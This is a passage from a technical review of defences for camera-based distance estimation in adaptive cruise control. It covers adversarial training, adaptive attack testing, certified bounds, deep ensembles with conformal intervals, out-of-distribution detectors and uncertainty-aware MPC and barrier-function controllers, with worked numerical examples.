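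The filters took about 20 ms per image, which fits within the 50 ms between openpilot's camera frames, but DiffPIR took one to two seconds, during which the gap in the worked case shrinks by 11 to 22 m. Adversarial training adds no delay while driving, and Chen and colleagues consider it a straightforward and effective defence. In their parallel tests on stop signs, more than 99% of detections were correct under every attack after diffusion restoration. Across both tasks, though, they conclude that no single defence fully protects against every type of attack. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* similarly reported in 2020 that none of four defences could detect all five attacks on driving networks.

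### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack designed for one network often works less well on another. If researchers add a defence and test it with old attack images, the error may fall only because those images were designed for the original network. A fair test is adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence and designs a new attack against the whole system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point in a 2018 paper, arguing that obscured gradients "give a false sense of security". Rounding, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. An attacker can counter random resizing by optimising the pattern for many random sizes at once.

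Testing a network only with attack images designed for a different network can make it seem safe when it is not. In transfer tests by Cheng and colleagues, images designed for their hardened network shifted the estimates of the original, undefended Monodepth2 by only 0.52 m, while images designed for Monodepth2 itself shifted them by 6.08 m.

The openpilot study probably has this weakness. Chen and colleagues drew their test images for adversarial training at random from the same collection of attacked frames as the training images, and they don't describe designing new attacks against each defence. Retraining the network on random noise alone cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 7.43 m, almost as much as training on mixed attacks. The simpler explanation is that any retraining changes the network enough to spoil attacks designed for the old version, although noise training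 can also make a network somewhat more stable. Random selection may also have put nearly identical neighbouring video frames in both the training and test sets.

| Reported gain | New attack designed against the defence? |
|---|---|
| Monodepth2, adversarial training: 6.08 to 0.25 m | Yes, digitally |
| Monodepth2, adversarial training: a printed patch on a real car no longer leaves a hole in the depth map | Not reported |
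| openpilot, adversarial training: 34.45 to 5.84 m | Apparently not |
| openpilot, randomisation: 34.45 to 5.04 m | Apparently not |
| openpilot, diffusion restoration: 34.45 to 4.98 m | Apparently not |

Even the adaptive result is not a worst case. Auto-PGD is usually a stronger attack than ordinary PGD, but at a limit of 10% of the brightness range it caused a smaller error on the hardened Monodepth2 (0.93 m, against 1.53 m for PGD). Auto-PGD therefore did not find the largest possible error, and PGD may not have either.

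### Broader and synthetic data

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar scenes is to train on more of them. As described earlier, this cut VA-DepthNet's error on a new dataset by more than two-thirds.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, though for steering rather than distance. For each of two simulated roads, the researchers trained one network only on clear-weather images and another on images of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks trained only on clear weather left the lane at night and in low sun on both roads, and in fog on one of them. The networks trained on all four conditions stayed in the lane in every condition and steered slightly better in clear weather. However, they also had two to three times as many units, and every network was tested on the same road it had trained on.

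Synthetic images can add scenes that fleets rarely record, such as an overturned lorry, with exact distances, but it is difficult to make them realistic in the ways that affect the network. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Training on fog that only looks right could therefore teach the network to handle the wrong image changes. Pasted objects carry a similar risk, since MonoDepth failed to detect a fridge until it had a shadow. Cheng and colleagues cut out cars with their shadows, and 100 people rated the results 7.7 out of 10 for overall realism.

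There is little evidence that protection against attacks carries over to unfamiliar scenes. Blur caused a smaller error in Cheng and colleagues' hardened network (0.19 m instead of 0.32 m), but a light-based attack caused nearly the same error (0.49 m instead of 0.51 m). Both errors were small even without hardening, and neither test involved fog, slopes or strange vehicles. Adversarial training also teaches a network to stay correct when a familiar image changes slightly, but an image of an overturned lorry differs from a familiar image in almost every pixel.

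Broad training doesn't seem to stop attacks either, since projected light patterns distorted the estimates of even Depth Anything V2.

### Guarantees instead of tests

Even an adaptive test can miss a stronger attack. A certified bound avoids this problem because it is a proven limit on how far the output can move under any input change in a defined set.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's estimates. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive several guarantees for such an average. The simplest states that it will move by less than a tolerance t for any change to the image smaller than

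R = σ √ln(1 + t²/C)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the variance of the network's estimates under that noise. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, where brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose t is 5 m and the noise gives the estimates a standard deviation of 5 m. R is then 0.83σ. The toy attack changes each of 150,528 values by 2 levels, which gives it a size of about 3.0, so σ would have to be about 3.7 for R to reach that size. That is several times the range from black to white, and no vehicle would be visible through such strong noise.

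Zhang and Frank's best method also uses the gradient and does better. For estimates of people's ages from images of 64 by 64 pixels, it guaranteed a tolerance of six years under changes of size up to 2.15 on average. Spread over all the pixel values, that is about 5 brightness levels each. A patch concentrates its changes, however, and turning just five values from black to white exceeds the limit. For the rotation of handwritten digits, the average guaranteed size was 0.21 with a tolerance of 10 degrees. In a separate check with less noise, the changes an attack needed were on average 3.4 times as large as the guaranteed size, so the guarantees are conservative. They are also statistical, and 2 of 100 guaranteed sizes were too large.

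Smoothing is slow and reduces accuracy on normal images. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies per face, which would mean 100,000 network runs a second at openpilot's 20 frames per second. For classifiers, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing usually requires training on noisy images, which lowers accuracy on clean ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds that guarantees for larger changes need more noise, which often lowers accuracy under smaller changes.

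Bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer, without adding noise, and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. Ghalan and colleagues applied it to their steering networks. For each point on the road, the range consisted of every blend between a clear image and the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. The calculation took a few minutes per condition and covered all the blends at once.

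Such a guarantee covers only one kind of change along a known route, not arbitrary pixel changes, and a half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image isn't the same as thinner fog. The networks were also tiny, with 5,152 to 101,888 units and a single output. The first layer alone of a typical distance network has 401,408 units if it applies 32 filters at every second pixel of a 224 by 224 image.

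The calculation can also miss what happens once the car starts to drift. In full-strength fog on the second road, the network trained on clear images had a calculated steering error of only 69% of the tolerance, yet the car left its lane on every lap. A drifting car sees the road from positions that the calculation did not include. This is a more likely cause than the one Ghalan and colleagues point to, a blend at 41% strength where the error just exceeded the tolerance. That blend can't explain the failure, because the car drove in full-strength fog. A guarantee for ACC would face the same problem of changing viewpoints, because every wrong distance changes the gap and therefore the next image.

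## Can the car tell that an estimate is unreliable?

Even a hardened network sometimes gets the distance wrong. ACC could cope with many of these errors if each estimate came with a trustworthy measure of uncertainty. The car can follow normally if the estimate is 45 m, give or take 1 m, but has reason to leave more room if the margin is 10 m. Some researchers train several networks and measure how much their estimates differ. Others build a separate detector that ignores the distance and checks whether the camera image resembles the training images.

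### Noise and ignorance

A distance estimate can be uncertain because the image doesn't contain enough information. A car 90 m away covers only a few pixels, and it may look almost the same at 85 or 95 m. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and more training examples don't remove it.

An estimate can also be uncertain because the network was trained on too few relevant examples. The network may misjudge the distance to an overturned lorry 45 m away even if the lorry appears large, sharp and well lit in the image. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and training on more examples of overturned lorries would reduce it.

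A single network can learn to predict the errors that noisy images cause, because its training set includes such images. For example, if its errors are large whenever the lead vehicle appears tiny in the image, it can learn to predict large errors for tiny vehicles. It can't learn to predict its errors in unfamiliar scenes this way, because the training set has no examples of those scenes.

### How a deep ensemble works

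Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan address both kinds of uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Each network outputs an estimated distance p and a variance σ², where σ is the typical size of the error. During training, engineers adjust the network to minimise this loss, summed over all the training images:

log σ² + (d − p)² / σ²

Here d is the true distance. The second term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the first stops the network from outputting a large σ for every image. If an estimate is wrong by 2 m, the loss is 14.6 with σ = 0.5 m, 2.4 with σ = 2 m and 4.6 with σ = 10 m. The loss is lowest when σ equals the actual error. The network can't predict the error in each image, so it learns the typical error for similar images. Training requires the true distances, but not the correct values of σ.

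The ensemble then combines the outputs of its n networks:

p = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

σ² = (1/n) Σ (σᵢ² + pᵢ²) − p²

The combined variance in the second formula is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their estimates around the mean. Disagreement between the networks therefore raises the combined variance, even if each network's own σ is small.

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a lead vehicle 45 m away, and each outputs a σ of 1 m:

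| Scene | Three estimates | Combined estimate | Combined σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44, 45 and 46 m | 45 m | 1.3 m |
| Unfamiliar, estimates differ | 38, 45 and 61 m | 48 m | 9.7 m |
| Unfamiliar, estimates agree | 59, 60 and 61 m | 60 m | 1.3 m |

The three networks often give different estimates in unfamiliar scenes because training has pushed them towards the same correct answer only in familiar ones. But the method can fail, as in the last row, where the combined estimate is 15 m too long and the ensemble gives no warning because all the networks make the same mistake.

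Networks that learn the same shortcut are likely to make the same mistakes. If every network relies on the position of a vehicle's lowest edge, they will all overestimate the distance to a high trailer. Li and colleagues tried to make their networks more diverse by using six different designs, random starting values and a different random 80% of the data for each. However, all the data came from the same simulated map, with the same car ahead in the same weather.

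### From a typical error to an interval

The ensemble's σ may be too small or too large, because it is a by-product of training. In a second paper from the group, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, correct this with split conformal prediction. The method uses errors on known examples to turn σ into an interval with a stated coverage rate, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true distance:

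1. Train the ensemble on one set of images.
2. Run it on a separate calibration set of n images with known distances, and calculate a score for each image, |estimate − truth| / σ.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new image, output the interval from p − qσ to p + qσ.

Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. For 80% coverage, q is the eighth score, 1.8. In the familiar scene above, the interval is 45 ± 2.3 m. When the estimates differ, the interval is 48 ± 17 m, which contains the true distance but is nearly useless as a measurement. When the networks agree on 60 m, the interval is 60 ± 2.3 m, and the true distance is far outside it.

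The 80% comes from an argument about rank. If the new image is of the same kind as the nine in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and new examples would not change their joint probability. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition. The first paper's assumption that errors follow a bell curve is not needed.

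The guarantee is an average over all images of that kind. An 80% interval could contain the true distance for 95% of cars and only 30% of lorries if lorries are rare enough. The guarantee also applies to single images rather than whole drives. At 20 images a second, the true distance may fall outside the interval in an average of four images each second, and since consecutive images are similar, these misses may come in long runs.

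A reliable range for closing speed is harder to give because the speed depends on two distances. Li and colleagues add the half-widths of the two distance intervals and divide by the time between the images, so they don't need to assume that the two errors are unrelated. With intervals of ±2.3 m and images one second apart, an estimated closing speed of 5 m/s has a range of 0.4 to 9.6 m/s. The guaranteed coverage also falls from 80% for each distance to 60% for the closing speed, because either distance may be outside its interval. The calculation assumes that the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed between the two images.

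### What the Michigan tests found

Both papers used the CARLA simulator and trained their networks on images of one car model, a 2020 Lincoln saloon, in clear weather at noon.

| | Ensemble alone | Ensemble with conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 | 3 |
| Image pairs for training | 20,706, including those for validation | 29,580 |
| Image pairs for calibration | none | 10,000 |
| Unfamiliar scenes | red fire engine in hard rain at sunset | hard rain at noon, clear night |
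| Deliberate attack | none | fast gradient sign method |

In a 20-second test under familiar conditions, the true distance stayed within one σ of the six-network ensemble's estimate. If σ were accurate and the errors followed the assumed bell curve, only about 68% of the true distances would be that close. The ensemble's σ was therefore probably too large for these images, which is safer than a σ that is too small.

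When Li and colleagues replaced the black saloon with the fire engine and changed the weather, the variance rose sharply. The test doesn't show which change was responsible, because the vehicle's size, colour and type, the rain and the light all changed at once.

In the second paper, the 80% intervals covered the true distance well in familiar conditions. They widened in hard rain and at night, and widened further as the attack became stronger. The whole calculation took about 14 ms per image pair on a desktop graphics processor, fast enough to keep up with openpilot's camera.

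These results are encouraging, but the tests covered only short distances. The first dataset stopped at 25 m. Beyond 20 m, the lead vehicle was just a black pixel in the small images, and the ensembles correctly output more uncertainty. ACC on a motorway needs estimates at 45 to 90 m, so a usable version would need higher-resolution images and new tests.

The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover rain, night or attacks, because those images are not exchangeable with calibration images taken at noon in clear weather. q stays fixed after calibration, so the interval can widen only if the networks output a larger σ or disagree more. The wider interval may still be too narrow. Suppose q is 1.8 and darkness raises σ from 1 to 3 m, but the error grows to 10 m. The interval widens from ±1.8 to ±5.4 m and still misses the true distance.

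The attack test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack may have widened the intervals. It works by raising a loss, apparently the training loss, since the paper uses the same symbol for both. That loss depends on the distance error and σ. When the error is smaller than σ, increasing σ raises the loss. When the estimate is exactly right, a small change to the image can raise the loss only through σ. An attack on accurate estimates would therefore increase σ, which would make the attack easier to detect.

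A sensible attacker would instead look for a change that lengthens every network's estimate by the same amount while keeping σ small. Neither paper tested such an adaptive attack. Using several networks makes such a change harder to find, but not impossible, since images altered to attack one network often work on others.

### Detectors that judge the image

An image detector doesn't need to estimate the distance. It flags images that differ from the training data, so it could give a warning even when all the distance networks agree on the same wrong answer. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) divides these detectors into several families. One relies on the outputs of a classifier, so it does not carry over directly to a network that outputs metres. The others are more relevant to ACC:

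- Reconstruction-based detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.
- Distance-based detectors convert the image into a list of features and measure how far these are from the features of training images.
- Density-based detectors model how common different images or features are in the training data and flag the rare ones.

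Density can be a misleading guide to whether an image is familiar. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which some density models assigned higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to images resembling their training data.

Distance-based detectors often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a value is relative to the normal spread of the data. A feature 3 units from its average is ordinary if it usually varies by 5 units, but very unusual if it varies by 0.5. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to networks that label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. Rejecting the most unusual pixels greatly reduced the share of wrong labels, even on datasets from other places and cameras, but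 left fewer pixels labelled. As an example of a safety requirement, they suggest an error measure of at most 15% with at least half the pixels still labelled. ACC can't reject pixels as freely, because they may belong to the lead vehicle.

Some detectors can also show what triggered the alarm. The detector in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) compares each image with a small set of stored training images. In the paper's example, an emergency-braking network trained only on scenes with cars ahead misjudged a person on a bike, and the car crashed. The detector flagged the image and marked the pixels around the rider.

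### Detecting rain before an emergency stop

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) tests two detectors on a task close to ACC. In the CARLA simulator, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car from about 100 m. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller was supposed to stop the car 1 to 3 m short. The network trained on images with rain levels of 0 to 20 out of 100, and its average error was 0.56 m. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 9 m and the car crashed.

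One detector scored each image by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other used a network trained to place the features of familiar images close to a central point, and scored each image by its distance from that point. Both compared each new score with the scores of 2,040 calibration images. The p-value is the fraction of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, so a small p-value means that the image is unusual. To avoid an alarm for every odd image, the detectors raised an alarm only after small p-values accumulated. This method is called conformal anomaly detection. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that their p-values are not independent, so the method's usual guarantees don't apply.

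Both detectors also had a version that gave more weight to the parts of the image that most influenced the distance estimate. This can prevent alarms caused by irrelevant objects. In one run, for example, the alarm level rose because the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct a speed-limit sign.

The tests had 108 runs with familiar rain levels and 92 in which the rain gradually exceeded level 20. The ranges cover different detector settings:

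| Detector | False alarms in 108 runs | Missed detections in 92 runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.9–1.0 s |
| Reconstruction error, weighted | 0–1 | 0–2 | 1.1–1.2 s |
| Distance from the centre | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.6–0.9 s |
| Distance from the centre, weighted | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.7–1.0 s |

Even the worst setting detected the heavy rain in 98% of runs. The distance-based detector was faster, which fits a wider pattern: such detectors are more dependable than reconstruction across different kinds of weather and attack. It also took only 2 to 4 ms per image. With 20 reconstructions per image, the autoencoder took about 65 ms, longer than the 50 ms between images.

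At 100 km/h, a car travels 17 to 33 m during these delays. The delays are counted from when the rain passed level 20, before it had much effect on the distance estimate, so the car relies on an unreliable estimate for only part of that distance. The detector would probably make more errors in new runs, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose its settings to give few false alarms and short delays, apparently in the same 200 runs.

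A further test of the detectors used real recordings and a network that estimated changes in the car's heading. In 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar clips of 20 seconds each, there were no false alarms and at most one missed detection. Detection took about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. This was a fairly easy test, because the familiar clips came from motorway-type roads in cloudy weather and the unfamiliar ones from residential streets in sunshine.

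Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors raised an alarm in all 105 simulated runs in which black lines were painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network, including the 36 in which the attack did not cause a crash. Faint pixel changes would probably be harder to detect. If an autoencoder's reconstruction is typically off by 10 brightness levels per pixel value, its squared error is about 100, and a change of 2 levels that is unrelated to the reconstruction error adds only about 4. Cai and Koutsoukos leave attacks designed to evade their detectors to future work.

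### Detectors built on foundation models

Keser and colleagues tested whether foundation models provide better features for detecting unfamiliar images. Their reference set was the training data of Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured how many unfamiliar images also passed. These are the missed shares for versions of three foundation models, each combined with the same density method:

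| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light simulated fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense simulated fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

No detector was best in every condition, and a detector that did well in one could do badly in another. GradNorm, an older method that uses a network's gradients, missed only 6% of images with dense simulated fog but 94% of those with inserted objects.

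The good results for real fog, night and snow may be partly due to a different camera or city, because those images come from a separate dataset called ACDC. The simulated fog used Cityscapes images, which rules out this explanation, and Grounding DINO missed 36% of the images with light fog. Light fog may be less dangerous for distance estimation, though, so missing it isn't necessarily a serious fault.

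An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong output. Keser and colleagues ran a pixel-labelling network on street images from India, then used a detector of unfamiliar images to keep only the quarter that most resembled the training data. The network's average overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The detector was therefore better than chance at finding images likely to cause errors, but the gain was modest. Unfamiliarity may be a similarly weak predictor of errors in distance estimation. For example, VA-DepthNet performed well in the dark after training on a few night images, so an alarm for darkness alone would often be unnecessary.

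### False alarms per hour of driving

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a benchmark can mean very frequent false alarms on the road. At 20 images a second, a camera records 72,000 images an hour. The threshold that Keser and colleagues used wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, which is 3,600 an hour, or one every second. Requiring five flagged images in a row would delay detection by a quarter of a second and, if the images were independent, cut false alarms to about one in 44 hours. But consecutive images are far from independent, so a speed-limit sign that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next four too.

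Cai and Koutsoukos count alarms per run, which is closer to what a driver would experience. The familiar run they describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, all 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. One false alarm in that time is a rate of about 5 an hour, and two is nearly 10. Even if there were none, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

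Suppose a dangerously unfamiliar scene occurs once in ten hours and the detector always catches it. If the detector also raises five false alarms an hour, 50 of every 51 alarms are false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and a car that braked hard at each alarm would have a worse phantom-braking problem than the one Tesla owners reported. False alarms do much less harm if the car only leaves a slightly larger gap while the uncertainty lasts, which is how the Michigan controllers use their intervals.

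A detector that sounds a warning or brakes hard therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 100 hours, testers need about 300 hours of varied, ordinary driving without a false alarm.

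## Can the controller stay safe when the estimate is uncertain?

A controller can allow for an uncertain estimate by planning as if the gap were at the short end of its plausible range. This safety margin has to grow over the plan, because an error in the distance also causes an error in the closing speed. The Michigan group built two controllers on this idea, one for each of the ensembles in the previous section.

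### Limiting the chance of coming too close

The first controller, from Li and colleagues, uses stochastic MPC, which treats the future gap as a range of values with probabilities. Every half second it plans the next three seconds in one-second steps. It looks for a plan with little acceleration, smooth changes, a speed near the driver's setting and a small speed difference from the lead vehicle. Each step also has a chance constraint:

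P(gap ≥ d_s + T_s v) ≥ 1 − ε

Here d_s is a fixed distance, T_s a time gap, v the planned speed and ε the accepted probability of being too close. If errors follow a bell curve, as Li and colleagues assume, this is the same as

predicted gap ≥ d_s + T_s v + zσ

where σ is the typical error of the predicted gap and z depends only on ε. In their tests, d_s was 15 m, T_s was zero, and ε was 20%, 40% and 60% for the three steps. The corresponding values of z are 0.84, 0.25 and −0.25. The table shows the smallest gap the controller may plan if the distance estimates have a typical error of 0.5 m or 3 m:

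| Time ahead | Accepted chance of being too close | Smallest planned gap, 0.5 m error | Smallest planned gap, 3 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20% | 15.7 m | 19.4 m |
| 2 s | 40% | 15.3 m | 17.0 m |
| 3 s | 60% | 14.5 m | 11.9 m |

At one second, more uncertainty means a larger gap, as intended, but at three seconds it means a smaller one, because z is negative when the accepted chance is above 50%. Li and colleagues deliberately relaxed the later limits because predictions become less certain further ahead. This does limited harm because the car replans long before three seconds have passed, but the last limit adds no caution.

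The formulas also understate the uncertainty because they treat the errors in distance and speed as unrelated, although the software computes the speed from the distances. If the newest distance estimate is too high, the lead vehicle seems both farther away and faster than it is. With a 0.5 m error in each frame, the paper's formulas give a typical error of 2.1 m after three seconds. Including the link between distance and speed errors raises it to 2.5 m.

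### Carrying an interval through the plan

The second controller, conformal tube MPC, does not use the bell curve. Li and colleagues start from the conformal intervals for the current distance and the distance one second earlier, then calculate every gap that could follow from them. This band of possible gaps is called a tube.

Suppose σ is 0.5 m in both frames. The speed uncertainty is (0.5 + 0.5)/1 = 1 m/s, so the distance uncertainty grows by 1 m every second. Both are then multiplied by the conformal quantile q, which sets the coverage. With the value of 1.8 from the previous section and a required gap of 10 m, the controller must plan for these gaps:

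| Time ahead | Distance uncertainty | Multiplied by q = 1.8 | Smallest planned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 2.7 m | 12.7 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | 4.5 m | 14.5 m |
| 3 s | 3.5 m | 6.3 m | 16.3 m |

The safety guarantee requires only that the current distance and the earlier one both lie inside their intervals. Each condition fails with a probability of at most α, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 2α, even if the failures are related. If both hold and the lead vehicle keeps its speed, the closing speed must also lie inside its range, and by the equations of motion every later gap lies inside the tube. The probability that the required gap is maintained throughout the three-second plan is therefore at least 1 − 2α, which is 60% for 80% intervals and 90% for 95% intervals.

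With a fixed q, there may be no plan that satisfies the constraint. The final version of the controller therefore chooses q itself, with a reward in the calculation for making it large. It then counts how many calibration scores are no larger than the chosen q. If n̂ of the n scores are, the miss rate is

α̂ = 1 − n̂/(n + 1)

and the stated probability of safety is at least 1 − 2α̂.

Take the nine calibration scores from the previous section, and suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s with an estimated gap of 20 m:

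| σ in both frames | Action over three seconds | Largest possible q | Stated probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | keep the same speed | 2.9 | at least 80% |
| 3 m | keep the same speed | 0.5 | no guarantee |
| 3 m | brake at 6 m/s² | 1.4 | at least 40% |

If q is negative, even the central estimate violates the constraints, and the car brakes at its limit of 6 m/s². A large σ alone doesn't trigger this response. In the second row, the central estimate is acceptable and q is positive, so the controller may continue with a very low stated probability. How hard it brakes depends on the weight the designers give to a large q.

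The proof for this version has a gap. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a q fixed before the new image arrives, but here q depends on the estimates from that image. The true probability of safety could be lower than stated if the network's errors are unusually large compared with σ in the scenes where the controller chooses a small q. Neither controller can correct an error that all the networks share, because such an error does not show up in σ.

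### How the controllers performed

Li and colleagues tested the first controller in 56 CARLA simulations. They took the lead vehicle's speeds from highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,500 vehicles on German motorways, and chose recordings in which the speed varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 4 m/s. Each run began with the ego vehicle 5 m behind the lead vehicle and 5 m/s faster, so the initial TTC was one second.

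The car returned to the 15 m gap within 4 seconds, and TTC was above 4 seconds for most of the simulated time. Most values below 2 seconds came from the dangerous starting position. The result is useful because braking at 2.5 m/s² from that position only just avoids a collision if the lead vehicle keeps its speed.

The chance constraint could not hold at the start of these runs, because the car began 10 m too close. The controller allows such violations at a penalty, and the probability guarantee applies only when there are none. The results show that the controller can recover from a bad position, but they don't test the guarantee during the recovery. Li and colleagues also report that jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stayed below 2 m/s³. If the car built up its braking from zero, it would need at least 4.4 m/s³ to avoid hitting a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed, so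 the reported figure probably leaves out the first moments.

The test in unfamiliar conditions was a single run behind the fire engine from the previous section. As the variance rose, the car slowed below its set speed. That is the intended response, but a wide vehicle can also look closer than it is, which would slow the car even if the controller did not use σ. Neither paper compares its controller with one that does not use uncertainty, so the benefit of including it has not been measured.

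For the second controller, Li and colleagues report one run in detail. The car started too close to the lead vehicle, braked hard and reached a safe gap after two seconds. The lead vehicle then slowed, and the car followed it instead of returning to its set speed. The controller replanned every 0.1 seconds, and each calculation took 0.06 milliseconds once the networks had produced their estimate. Li and colleagues say this run empirically validates the probability bound, but one successful run can't show whether a 60% or a 90% bound is correct. For unfamiliar conditions, they provide a demonstration video rather than measurements.

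### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one three-second plan, and a car that replans every 0.1 seconds makes 36,000 plans an hour. With 10,000 calibration images, the smallest miss rate the method can certify is 1 in 10,001, which gives a bound of 99.98% per plan. That would allow about seven plans an hour to fail. Most failures would mean a gap slightly under 10 m rather than a crash, and the next plan could correct them. But the bound is of little use for estimating the probability of completing a journey safely.

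The assumption that the lead vehicle keeps its speed is a more serious limitation. If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for three seconds, the gap is 27 m shorter than predicted, while the tube in the example allowed for only 6.3 m. Frequent replanning helps, but the speed estimate is an average over the last second, so even with perfect distance estimates it would overstate the speed of a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² by 3 m/s.

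The required gap doesn't make up for this. Both papers set T_s to zero, so the required gap is the same at every speed. At 20 m/s, a 10 m gap is a time headway of half a second, whereas Seyffarth's rule of 4 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel requires 34 m. A high probability of keeping a 10 m gap therefore doesn't imply a high probability of avoiding a crash if the lead vehicle brakes hard.

Longer gaps would have been difficult to test with these cameras. The first paper's training distances ended at 25 m, but stopping from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 33 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s that first gets a reliable estimate at 25 m would hit a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h), even if it braked fully at once. A 25 m range is enough to keep a 10 m gap if the closing speed is below about 13 m/s.

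Extending the range creates another problem, because the typical error in a geometric distance estimate quadruples when the distance doubles. Suppose σ is 0.5 m at 20 m and both vehicles travel at the same speed. With q = 1.8, the lowest gap in the three-second tube is 13.7 m, which is acceptable. At 60 m, σ is 4.5 m and the lowest gap is 3.3 m, so a controller with a fixed q would brake for the more distant vehicle but not the closer one. Designers therefore can't simply add a worst-case margin at long range, although combining many frames would reduce the uncertainty.

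### Error limits and barrier functions

Another approach replaces probabilities with a fixed limit on the perception error. Li and colleagues place a 2020 design by Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye in this group. If the distance error can never exceed a known limit, the controller can allow for the worst case, and its guarantee is certain instead of probable. Such a limit is hard to find. Li and colleagues note that the 2020 design is restricted to familiar conditions, where a limit from test data has some chance of holding.

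An error limit large enough to cover attacks or unfamiliar vehicles would make ACC unusable. By the tube calculation, a 1 m limit on the error in each distance estimate grows to 7 m after three seconds. A 15 m limit, about the size of the errors in the attack on openpilot, grows to 105 m over the same time.

A control barrier function needs no multi-second plan. It is a formula h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, and the controller limits how fast h may fall. The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. For ACC, h could be the gap minus 4 m minus one second of travel. The acceleration must then satisfy

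acceleration ≤ (γh − closing speed) / 1 s

where γ sets how quickly the car may approach the boundary.

The car from the first section is travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, so h is 11 m. With γ = 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is 0.5 m/s², and the car may still accelerate gently. If the true gap could be 2 m shorter than estimated and the closing speed 1 m/s higher, the limit drops to −1.5 m/s² and the car has to brake. The controller makes the smallest change to the normal command that satisfies the limit, so it changes the command only near the safety boundary. But it relies on the same uncertainty estimate as MPC, so neither method is reliably safe if the estimated interval is too narrow.

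### When caution changes the data

Calibration data can become unrepresentative when the weather changes, as in the previous section, or when engineers install a new controller. Suppose they collect calibration images while the car follows at 20 m. The new controller adds a margin based on those images and follows at 30 m. The margin is too small at that distance because the same pixel error causes 2.25 times the distance error.

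*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this circularity can make a safe system unsafe. In its example, the model of a simple system has the effect of the control backwards. The calibration runs always push the system away from danger, but a barrier-function controller with a margin calculated from those runs pushes it towards danger at the boundary. The paper's remedy is to change the controller in small steps, collect new calibration data after each step and limit how much the errors may grow between steps. The example is artificial, and the method is for errors in a model of the system's motion rather than in a camera, but the remedy could still suit ACC.

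Other drivers also react to a cautious car, for example by moving into the longer gap. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning one that the controller causes. Binny also proposes repeated recalibration. An ACC system calibrated on steady following would have few examples of the cut-ins that its caution makes more likely.

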